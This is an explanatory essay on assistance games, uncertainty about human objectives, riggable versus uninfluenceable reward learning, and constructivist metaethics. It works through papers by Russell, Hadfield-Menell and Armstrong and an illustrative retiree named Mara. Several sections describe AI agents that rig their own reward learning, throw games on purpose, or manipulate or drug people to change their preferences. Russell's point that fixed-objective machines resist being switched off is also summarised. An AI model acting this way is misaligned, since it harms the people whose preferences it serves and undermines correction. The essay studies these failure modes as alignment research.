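# Can a machine be uncertain about values that do not exist yet?

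## How a machine can be unsure what people want

In AI research, objective uncertainty is a machine's uncertainty about what the people it serves want, expressed as probabilities over possible objectives. One proposal for safe AI is to build machines that start with this uncertainty, learn what people want from what they say and do, and act cautiously in the meantime. The usual mathematics treats the human objective as a fixed fact that the machine has not found yet. But some philosophers hold that people partly create their values by judging, choosing and reasoning. If they are right, a machine that takes part in that process may help shape the values it is meant to learn.

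### Rewards, priors and evidence

An AI system that chooses between actions needs some way of ranking what they lead to. The standard way is a reward function, which assigns each outcome or action a number based on how good someone considers it. The system then looks for the policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected total reward. Writing the reward function is the hard part. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over.

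The designer can leave part of the rule open. A reward parameter θ specifies which of the possible reward functions is the human's, and the machine starts with a prior, the probability it gives each value of θ before seeing any evidence. When the person acts, the machine updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability of that action if that θ were the true one, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

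The 2016 paper gives an example in which a person's reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, and the robot's prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The robot can make 50 of each item or 90 of one kind. Under this prior, 90 of one kind has an expected reward of 45, while the mixed batch has a reward of 50 whatever θ is, so the robot should make the mixed batch. Suppose the person first makes two items herself. The robot expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is above 2/3. If she makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is below 1/3, with an average of 1/6. The expected reward for 90 staples is then 90 × 5/6 = 75, so this one observation is enough for the robot to switch from the mixed batch to staples.

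The answer depends heavily on the prior, and there is no general way to choose one. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, suggested that a company with many users could fit a prior to data, while someone checking for worst cases should include as broad a set of reward functions as possible. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that a learner can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that gives the truth zero probability, because no evidence can raise it above zero. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a social network that measures how much people engage with it but not how much they regret it. In his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he studies a robot that may depart from a person's orders when it expects to do better. If the robot's model omits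 something the person cares about, it keeps making mistakes indefinitely, and a value that nobody holds yet is easy to omit.

### Russell's reason for building in doubt

The case for making machines unsure what people want comes mainly from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works for chess. Outside the laboratory, he argues, people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed objective will try to ensure that it succeeds, for example by acquiring resources and defending itself against anyone who tries to interfere. The same error in the objective does more harm when the machine is more capable.

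Russell's replacement has three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what these are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He lists several results that follow under suitable assumptions, including that such a machine never has an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

Russell is explicit, though, that uncertainty alone does not change what the machine does. If no further evidence can arrive, the machine can average its possible objectives and pursue the average exactly as if it were certain. The new model differs from the old one only because the machine keeps getting information about preferences from people while it runs. So there must be preferences for that information to describe.

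### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a formal model under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is the base case of what researchers now call assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. The 2016 definition has these parts:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
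- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- Θ, a set of possible "static reward parameters" that only the human observes;
- one reward function for both players, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the parameter θ;
- P₀, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together;
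- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins by drawing a starting state and a value of θ at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, which gives the robot its prior. In every round, both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action. They receive the same reward, but the robot's policy may depend only on the history of states and actions, so it learns about θ only through what the human does. The robot can share the human's reward function without sharing the human's tastes. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to have the coffee ready, not to want coffee itself.

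Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human gains by teaching the robot her preferences. In the office-supplies game, a person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Making two staples would give her a reward of 1.02, and making one of each only 1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, and to one of each by making a mixed batch, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that in the best joint strategy everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 makes one of each. They also prove that an optimal robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, not the whole history.

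The word "static" is important in the definition because it means that θ cannot change, although the state s can change every round. Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses much the same set-up, with a θ that only the human observes and a starting distribution that both players know.

### Mara asks for help

Mara has just retired. She asks a software assistant to help her take up either painting or local politics. Help with the right project is worth 10 to her, and help with the wrong one is worth 0. The assistant can ask her first which project is right, but the time and annoyance this causes reduces the value to her by 1. Its prior probability that painting is the right project is 0.6.

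If the assistant acts at once, it should pick painting, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 4 for politics. If it asks, Mara tells it which project she prefers and it helps with that one. Subtracting 1 for the question leaves a value of 10 − 1 = 9, which is 3 more than acting at once. More generally, if the assistant has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of p in the likelier project, acting at once has an expected value of 10p, so asking is better as long as p is below 0.9.

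The assistant can also learn without asking. Suppose it sees Mara spend a whole evening reading council minutes, which it considers three times as likely if she prefers politics than if she prefers painting. The weights become 0.6 × 1 for painting and 0.4 × 3 for politics, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. Acting at once now means choosing politics, which is worth about 6.7, while asking is still worth 9.

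By Russell's point about averaging, an assistant that could not gather evidence by asking or watching would score painting at 6 and politics at 4, and it would behave just like a machine that was certain of those two values.

### When Mara has no preference yet

The 9 depends on the assumption that Mara has an answer to give. Suppose instead that she has been retired for three weeks, has never held a brush or sat on a committee, and says truthfully that she has no preference. She could lack a preference in several ways, which call for different treatment.

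| Case | What is true of Mara |
|---|---|
| Existing but unknown | One project already suits what she wants. The assistant does not know which, and she may not have found out either. |
| Coming regardless | She will have a preference by spring, and it will be the same one whatever the assistant does. |
| Not yet settled | No fact about her, now or to come, yet makes either project the one she wants. |
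| Dependent on the machine | If the assistant books an art class she will come to want painting. If it introduces her to a councillor she will come to want politics. |

The 2016 game assumes that Mara's preference already exists and that she knows it, though the robot does not. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that she knows it. In its model, there are several options with unknown average payoffs. In each round the person suggests an option and the robot decides which one to take. The person sees the payoff, but the robot sees only her suggestions. If she most often suggests whichever option has done best so far, a robot that makes sure she keeps sampling every option can shrink the average loss per round to zero over time. A robot that assumes she already knows what she likes, and so takes her most frequent suggestion, can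 get stuck on a poor option permanently. For Mara, this means trying each project for a few sessions before the assistant infers much from her choices. But the payoffs depend on a θ drawn once, at the start, so the sessions help her discover what she likes without changing it.

A preference that will form whatever the machine does fits the model less neatly, because the person can't observe it yet either. Mara's preference in spring is a definite fact about the future, so one could call it θ and keep the prior of 0.6. But asking her today subtracts 1 and tells the machine nothing, so it is worth 5, less than the 6 from acting at once. Waiting until spring and asking then is worth 9, minus whatever she loses from the delay.

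*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem. It lets the human's preference differ from round to round, provided the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The human sees each preference as it arrives. The paper measures regret, the shortfall against the best pair of policies the human and assistant could have chosen in hindsight. Its algorithms guarantee about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of that pair's total reward, minus an amount whose average per round approaches zero as play continues.

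They also prove that the condition matters. If an opponent may choose each preference after seeing how the earlier rounds went, there are games in which every learning algorithm falls behind the full hindsight total by a fixed amount per round, no matter how long it plays. With three possible preferences and two signals to convey them, the loss is at least a sixth of the maximum reward. This is a worst case, because the opponent picks whichever preference the pair is most likely to get wrong, and people's tastes don't develop to defeat an assistant. Mara's preferences could respond to the assistant in far gentler ways, and the theorem doesn't establish how well it could do then. A further difficulty is that hindsight regret compares policies on the same sequence of preferences. If preferences respond to the assistant, another policy would have met a different sequence.

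None of these models covers a preference that is not yet settled or one that depends on the machine. If the preference is unsettled, θ has no true value for the prior to be about, unless constructivists are right that truths about value are fixed by what follows from a standpoint of valuing, and Mara's existing judgments already imply an answer. If the preference depends on the machine, the facts are about what each of the assistant's actions would lead to. Learning then becomes riggable, meaning that the learner's own actions can shift, on average, which objective it ends up with. Real people will often have preferences of more than one kind. Mara's taste for company may be long settled, while her interest in planning law depends on whom she happens to meet.

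Hadfield-Menell and Russell, who helped build the framework, both acknowledge the gap. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell distinguished two readings of θ. If θ stands for something like a person's overall welfare, it may well be static, but the person can hardly be said to observe it at the start. If it stands for how the person feels from day to day, the assumption that it doesn't change is, in his words, "just wrong". Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems, including both the philosophical question of how to decide for someone whose preferences change and the practical question of how to avoid giving AI systems an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

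### How far the method has come

The method now works on fairly large problems when the preferences exist but are unknown. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in a simulation of the block-building game Minecraft. The human sees a goal house, θ, but the assistant does not. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 point for each mistake. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

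Standard reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find a policy that earns more reward, failed here. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts the human's next action and estimates how likely each type of block is to belong at each position in the grid. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses those probabilities to plan. Paired with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method.

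The researchers also compared it with two imitation-based assistants, whose training resembles that of code-completion tools and the first stage of training a chatbot. With a more realistic simulated human, the results were:

| Assistant | Share of goal completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
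| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then had 16 people each build the same house alone and with three different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and an expert human player 4.0. They were impressed that when a player corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would clear the others. The study is small, and it doesn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that assistance games are meant to replace, because that method does not transfer easily to a game with a second player.

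The experimenters assigned each participant a house design and displayed it in the game, so the goal existed in full before the first block was placed. The designs came from an earlier project that had asked people to build any house they liked. Some of those builders presumably decided on the roof only when they got to it, but the assistance game starts from the finished house. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a similar extension to chatbots. Developers would collect written task descriptions, have one language model play a user with a given task, and have another judge whether the assistant completed it. The simulated user would again have its task before the conversation starts.

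## What separates learning an objective from choosing one

An assistance game draws θ before anyone acts, so the machine can learn θ but cannot change it. Many other designs lack this protection. If a machine takes its objective from what people say and can also affect what they say, it may score better by changing their answers than by learning them. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traced the problem to a conflict between following the values a machine has now and learning the ones it will have later, which gives the machine a reason to manipulate the learning.

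A description of a machine can easily make choosing an objective sound like learning one. In the 2020 post *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong imagines a coin that someone has flipped and left on a rock. An agent can visit the coin in an hour, and must estimate the chance that it will show heads an hour after that. The agent starts at one half and updates on what it last saw. But it can also pick the coin up during its visit and put it back heads up. If the coin determines the agent's objective, the agent chooses its objective by doing this, even though it had a prior and updated it on evidence.

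### Two conditions on learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed a formal test for distinguishing learning an objective from choosing one. Their agent takes a fixed number of actions and gets an observation after each one. The full record of actions and observations is its history, h. An environment, μ, determines the probability of each possible observation, given the history so far and the agent's next action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has a prior, ξ, over the possible environments. A reward function assigns a number to each complete history.

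A reward-learning process, ρ, is any rule that gives each reward function a probability once the history is complete, written P(R | h, ρ). The definition is deliberately broad. It covers an agent that asks its programmer for an objective, and also one that writes an objective on the ground and reads it back. The agent then picks the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

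The agent scores each possible history with the reward functions it would hold at the end of that history. If an action leads to an objective that is easy to satisfy, this raises the action's score.

Learning is uninfluenceable if the objective depends on the environment alone. Formally, there must be some η that gives probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every complete history

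P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

Learning an objective is ordinary Bayesian inference. The agent's history is evidence about which environment it is in, and the environment determines the objective, or at least the probability of each possible objective.

A learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the history onwards, the agent's expected reward function is the same under every policy. Otherwise it is riggable. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, so an agent with equal chances of ending up with R₁ and R₂ has the expected reward function ½R₁ + ½R₂. Ordinary learning about facts is also unriggable. Someone who is 60% sure of rain may become more or less sure after checking the forecast, but on average she should expect to stay at 60%. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's choice of policy does not change its present probabilities for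 the environments.

### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask one parent and take the answer as final. The banker reward function, R_B, gives 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1, because in this story banking is the easier way to get reward. In the four possible environments, both parents would say banker, both would say doctor, or they would disagree in one of two ways. The child's prior over these environments determines what kind of learning this is.

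| Child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents agree on a career for the child, an answer already exists, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, and it learns nothing from the reply.

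With four equally likely combinations, the child can't make either answer more likely, so the process is unriggable. But no η fits it. Suppose the environment is one where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of R_B, so η would have to give R_B probability 1 in every environment still possible, including this one. Asking the father would likewise require η to give R_D probability 1 in this environment, and η can't give both rewards probability 1. The objective in this environment therefore depends on which parent the child asks.

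The same reasoning applies to every other prior. The learning is unriggable when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and uninfluenceable only when both are impossible. In every case, the child follows the same rule and believes whichever parent it asks. So an engineer can't tell from the update rule alone whether a machine is learning its objective or choosing it.

Mara's cases divide in a similar way. The assistant can learn her preference without influencing it if she already has it or will form it whatever the assistant does. If her preference depends on whether the assistant books the art class or the meeting with the councillor, the learning is riggable, and an assistant that is better at buying paint than at lobbying has a reason to book the class. As in the case with four equal chances, suppose she has a 60% chance of preferring painting after either outing, but might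 come out of the class with one preference and out of the meeting with the other. The assistant can't make either preference more likely, but its choice of outing can still decide which one she ends up with.

### How each kind of learning fails

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong if it is influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white or black, and it gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. With or without the swap, there is a probability of one half that its reward will be for a white win, so the average objective stays the same and the process is unriggable. But the swap changes which objective goes with which side, so the agent now gets its reward when its own side loses, and it's much easier to lose a game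 on purpose than to win one.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor, and that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Under R_B, asking the mother is worth 9 and asking the father 10. Under R_D, the values are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right. But the child scores each choice by the objective it would hold afterwards, so it compares 9 for the mother with 1 for the father, and asks the mother.

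Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never picks a policy that is certain to do worse than some other policy under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, the original reward functions can be replaced with others, while preserving their averages, in a way that makes the optimal agent pick such a policy. A particular agent with a riggable process may therefore avoid such policies, but only because of the rewards it happens to have.

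The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a more disturbing example in a comment on the post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. An agent's designers have arranged its possible reward functions so that each gives more reward for asking a person first than for acting without asking. If the agent gives someone heroin unasked, it sees their ecstasy and ends up with a reward function that scores giving heroin at 5 and asking at 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it ends up with one that scores giving heroin at −1 and asking at 1. Asking scores 2 points higher under both functions, but the agent compares the 5 it would get for giving heroin unasked with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives the heroin. It seemed wrong to Shah that the agent knows beforehand how it will update on its own action.

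### The experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem. From the agent's starting square, money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent asks a parent by walking onto that parent's square. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1 under both. The standard agent gives each career a probability of one half until it asks, then adopts the answer of whichever parent it reaches first. The comparison agent applies a counterfactual remedy from the same paper and takes the mother's answer as correct, whether or not it asks her.

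| What the agent believes about the parents | Comparison agent | Standard agent, nominal value | Standard agent, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both will say doctor | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the comparison agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent also knows what she would say, but it can become certain of R_B only by hearing her say it, so it loses 0.4 by walking to her and back to ask a pointless question.

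The opposite happens when both parents would say doctor. If the standard agent asks, its objective will be worth at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it can collect the money and count half of the 10, for a nominal 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for one step. So it avoids both parents and takes the money, although it knows what they would say. Under the doctor reward function, it receives only the step penalty, for a total of −0.1.

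When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, for a nominal value of 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent pursues what the mother would call the wrong career and gets −0.3, so its average over all the cases is 2.45.

This last result is a loss only if the mother is right. If the father were right, the standard agent would really earn its 5.2. The losses from the pointless question and the refusal to ask don't depend on which parent is right. In the first case, going straight to the money saves steps under both reward functions, and in the second, both parents would say doctor. One can work out all these values by hand, but the experiments also show that Q-learning, an ordinary trial-and-error method, finds these policies without anyone programming the agent to manipulate anything. The researchers ran it 1,000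 times for each set-up.

Making real systems uninfluenceable would be hard. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle many details rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

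### Real facts or bookkeeping

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history. The construction may require a larger set of environments, but it doesn't change the agent's predictions about what it will observe. The choice of policy depends only on the expected reward function, so the optimal behaviour is also unchanged, and an unriggable agent acts exactly as if it were learning a fact about the world.

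It's less clear that there has to be any such fact. In the example of the child, the parents' answers have four equally likely combinations, and the paper's redescription assigns a true objective to each. When both parents would say banker, it is 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, which is worth 14.5. When both would say doctor, it is 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B, worth −3.5, and when they disagree it is the plain average, worth 5.5. If the child hears "banker" from its mother, the true objective is equally likely to be worth 14.5 or 5.5, which average to 10, the value of R_B. If it hears "doctor", −3.5 and 5.5 average to 1, the value of R_D. The averages come out right, but nobody in the story wants the child to pursue one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The construction also isn't unique, since other assignments would give the same averages.

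In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), Armstrong redescribes the situation more naturally. A ghost has an opinion about the career and possesses whichever parent the child (in this post, a robot) decides to ask. There are now only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and the child can find out which one it is in. Since the child asks only one parent, each answer it might hear is as probable as before. The ghost could be replaced by parents who agreed on an answer beforehand.

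Armstrong also explains how extra information can separate these stories. Suppose the child finds its father's diary and learns that he would say banker. If the parents' opinions are independent, the mother is still equally likely to say either. Asking the father is now worth 10 and asking the mother 5.5, so the learning becomes riggable. If the child finds the ghost's diary instead, its prediction for both parents changes by the same amount, because both answers have the same cause. He concludes that unriggable learning without a common cause is unstable, and that true information usually makes it riggable.

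The same test applies to Mara. Suppose the assistant discovers that she loved drawing at school. If she has one underlying inclination, this should raise the chance that she ends up painting by the same amount whether the assistant books the art class or the meeting with the councillor. But if it discovers that the councillor is unusually charming, and this changes only what she would want after the meeting, her eventual preference depends partly on the assistant's choice, even if she initially had the same chance of ending up painting under either booking.

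The chess example is a stronger reason not to read too much into the theorem. Its learning process is unriggable, so it too can be redescribed as uninfluenceable, and the optimal policy is still to lose on purpose. But the redescription has to include environments in which the coin's result depends on whether the agent has swapped its objectives. Armstrong acknowledges in *Learning and manipulating learning* that the larger set may have to include "impossible" environments. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a suitable fact can be written into the model, and the world may contain no such fact.

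Even a fact that exists may be the wrong one to learn from. In the same post, an AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask either of two guards, one of whom always lies. Armstrong counts it as proper learning if the AI asks one at random and takes the answer as true. But the answer "cake" establishes only that either the guard is honest and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and people prefer death. The AI then pursues cake, which may be the opposite of what people want. A more careful AI would first work out which guard is honest and commit to an objective only once it is sure. But it could rig this process by stopping its investigation just before it would have to accept an objective that is hard to satisfy.

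### Does a fixed reward remove the problem?

Assistance games seem to avoid all this, because learning a θ fixed from the start is uninfluenceable by construction. Armstrong replied in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020) that the prior is of little use until we decide how behaviour should change it. Someone who keeps returning to a restaurant for its Sichuan hot pot probably likes the dish, but perhaps not if she owes money to the mobster who owns the place. An AI needs an assumption that connects what people do with what they want, which Armstrong calls a bridging law.

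In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the usual assumption linking behavior to values is that people know their true reward function and act on it rationally, apart from some random noise. Armstrong thinks both parts of this assumption are false. An AI that relied on it might conclude that drugging people with heroin satisfies their preferences, because they would then ask for more. It would be more accurate to assume that people are biased and have an imperfect impression of their reward function, but this leaves open how the impression is imperfect, which way the biases go, and who counts as the same person after, say, brain surgery.

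Shah defended assistance games in the comments. He agreed that an agent can rig its learning if one part of it estimates the reward by a fixed update rule and another part, which knows more about the world, picks actions to push the estimate up. But an assistance game has a single system that maximises expected reward under the prior. An optimal policy has to treat evidence about the reward as a Bayesian would, because the reward is unknown but fixed, and rigging would violate this requirement. Shah also said that within one run of the game, a person can't start out not wanting heroin and later want it. If that can happen in the real world, the policy would be suboptimal there.

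Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that the person in an assistance game will try to signal what she wants. Armstrong accepted that this makes such games slightly safer, because the person can explicitly refuse heroin. But he thought it would matter little with a very capable AI, which could predict when she would refuse and when she would agree.

His longer answer, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, argues that a fixed reward rules out less than it seems to. Suppose a patient's true reward function favours operating if she consents and leaving her alone if she doesn't. If the operation would help her, an AI certain of this reward function still has a reason to talk her into consenting. It behaves as an agent rigging its learning would, even though it isn't rigging any. He also questions how much "fixed" means. One can describe a person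 as wanting food when hungry and not when full, or as always wanting not to be hungry, and an AI would act the same under either description.

Armstrong next objects that people do not know their true reward function. A person would normally refuse heroin if asked today, and would normally ask for more if someone had already forced it on her, but wording the question differently could reverse either answer. An AI that assumes she knows what she wants must find a reward function that fits all these answers. One candidate is that heroin is bad for her if she is asked first and good for her if it is forced on her first. Once that candidate looks plausible, the part of the AI that estimates rewards can rate forcing heroin on her as the best action, and the part that chooses actions can select it, without either part manipulating the other.

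He also considers people who learn new preferences, such as a woman who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI gently argue her into trying some. They would not let it do the same with heroin, and they would not want it to stop her tastes from ever changing. To a very powerful AI, arguing with her and forcing her might look almost the same, so someone has to build the difference into the bridging law.

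Shah replied that he had claimed only that an agent with an optimal policy for some assistance game won't rig the learning relative to that game's prior, not that writing down an assistance game makes an AI safe. He agreed that assuming rational humans would be "very strange and probably unsafe", and he called people learning new preferences "a challenge that assistance games don't even come close to addressing". Armstrong acknowledged that he had misunderstood Shah and agreed that there is no rigging if the prior is over things the AI really can't influence. But an AI that starts with even odds on cake and death and updates on whatever its programmer says has what looks like a prior and an update rule, and its learning is still entirely riggable.

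By the end, Shah and Armstrong disagreed about very little of the mathematics. Shah's result holds if there is a fixed reward and the model connects it correctly to behaviour. Most of Armstrong's examples fail one of these conditions, but his consent example meets both. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* made a similar point with an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is how much its teacher smiles. Its learning process is unriggable, and also uninfluenceable because the objective is the same in every environment, yet the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. These properties keep the agent from influencing its own objective, but they don't protect the person it learns from.

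A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier post in which Armstrong defines the term, discussed whether people have a fixed reward to learn. The commenter said that optimists about value learning, such as Russell and Hadfield-Menell, would ask why anyone should consider a learner that doesn't treat human values as already determined. A pessimist, the commenter said, would answer that "human terminal values don't actually exist at the initial time", because people construct them by reflecting. Armstrong replied that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was "bias free in principle, but not in practice", for roughly the pessimist's reasons.

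Another participant objected that the values already exist, implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain runs. The participant asked why the person should care now how a long reflection comes out if her values appear only at the end of it. If she does care, she already has the value that matters. The first commenter replied that a person can care today about having a nice time, staying in control of her AI systems and how her reflection goes, but that values about the long-run future of the universe, detailed enough to act on, come only from doing the reflecting.

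## What constructivism says is already settled

Whether a person's values exist before she has reflected on them is close to an older question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what, if anything, makes claims about value true. Realists think some of these claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Constructivists think their truth depends on what people would agree to, or on what follows from what they already value. On most versions of constructivism, a machine has something to learn even before anyone has done the reasoning, because people's judgments have consequences that they haven't worked out yet.

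### Procedures, agents and standpoints

The political philosopher John Rawls brought the word "constructivism" into moral theory in his 1980 Dewey Lectures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), he worried about political arguments in which each side claims to see the moral truth and accuses the other of being blind to it. He wanted people who disagree about value to be able to reach objective answers by reasoning about what to do, without appealing to moral truths that hold independently of their reasoning.

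Rawls's example of a procedure that creates its own right answer is gambling. If people make a series of fair bets, the distribution of cash at the end is fair, whatever it is. Suppose four friends start with £25 each and one leaves with all £100. Nobody could have worked out beforehand that she ought to have £100, and there is no separate standard by which the result could be unfair. Before the first bet, then, there is no fair final distribution for a machine to learn.

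Constructivists about morality usually have a hypothetical procedure in mind, though. The right principles are the ones people would agree to if they deliberated under certain conditions, whether or not they ever do. If the conditions allow only one result, it is already as definite as the answer to a long sum that nobody has done, and a machine can have a credence about it. If equally good deliberators could reach different results, there is no single result for the machine to have a credence about. Some philosophers think that deliberation over values has to actually take place, just as the friends have to actually play their game.

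Christine Korsgaard developed a Kantian version of constructivism, which she calls procedural realism. It holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Her opponents, the substantive realists, think the procedures are correct because they track facts that exist independently of them. Korsgaard starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Someone who decides that it does is treating their end as worth pursuing, and Korsgaard argues that they must then also value their own capacity to choose ends. She argues that consistency also requires them to value the same capacity, which she calls humanity, in everyone else. These requirements apply even if the person hasn't noticed them. In the blog Philosophy Etc's (2009) summary, humanity has value because anyone who saw what their existing values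 imply would come to value it.

If this argument works, there is already a moral fact for a machine to learn, and it is the same for everybody, even a Mafioso who has never cared about it. Critics reply that something can be a condition of all value without being valuable itself. Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument tells Mara's assistant little. Korsgaard thinks that practical identities, such as being an artist or a French citizen, also create special obligations, but only for people who endorse them on reflection. Mara hasn't endorsed being a painter or a councillor, and respect for humanity permits both.

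Sharon Street's version, which she calls Humean, starts from the individual. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street, 2010), she argues that the usual description of constructivism in terms of procedures is inadequate, and that a description should start from the practical standpoint, meaning all of a person's evaluative judgments. Roughly, a claim about a person's reasons is true if it follows from that person's standpoint together with the ordinary facts. In her earlier *Constructivism about Reasons* (Street, 2008), the test is whether the claim "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of the person's other judgments about reasons.

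Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, retells Street's example of two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Neither is making a mistake, because neither has any other value to test its one value against. The first organism has a reason not to eat a poisonous plant, even if it doesn't know the plant is poisonous. The second has a reason to eat it.

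Street tries to derive the rules of scrutiny from what it is to make a judgment at all. Suppose Joe says he absolutely must be home before midnight, knows the last train is the only way to get there, and says he has no reason whatever to catch it. In her view, he isn't making a judgment at all, not even a bad one, just as a person without children isn't a parent. Rules this thin don't lead everyone to the same morality. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted above all to make people suffer would have reason to torture them. Korsgaard denies that such a person could exist.

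### What influence can change

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines realism as the view that at least some evaluative facts hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Suppose a machine talked everyone into admiring cruelty. A realist who thinks cruelty is bad independently of our attitudes would say that everyone was now wrong, since the machine had changed only their beliefs. On Street's view, if the change went deep enough, they would not be wrong, because their reasons would have changed too.

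The two views agree about shallower influence. Street points out in the same paper that an antirealist can allow someone to have a reason she doesn't think she has, since that depends on whether she would accept it once she had made all her judgments fit together. If a machine persuades Mara that she has no reason to see a doctor about her chest pains, she still values staying alive, and that value still gives her a reason to go. The machine has made her mistaken on either view. The views disagree only when the influence changes the judgments that support the rest.

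Realism also doesn't stop a machine from influencing θ if θ stands for which project would satisfy Mara. Many people think it is good for a person to get what she wants, and a realist can hold that this principle is true independently of anyone's attitudes. Berker's handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) discusses theories of this kind as a puzzle for Street's distinction between realism and antirealism, because what they recommend depends on people's attitudes even if the principle's truth does not. A machine can't alter such a principle, but it can easily alter what the principle recommends for Mara by altering what she wants.

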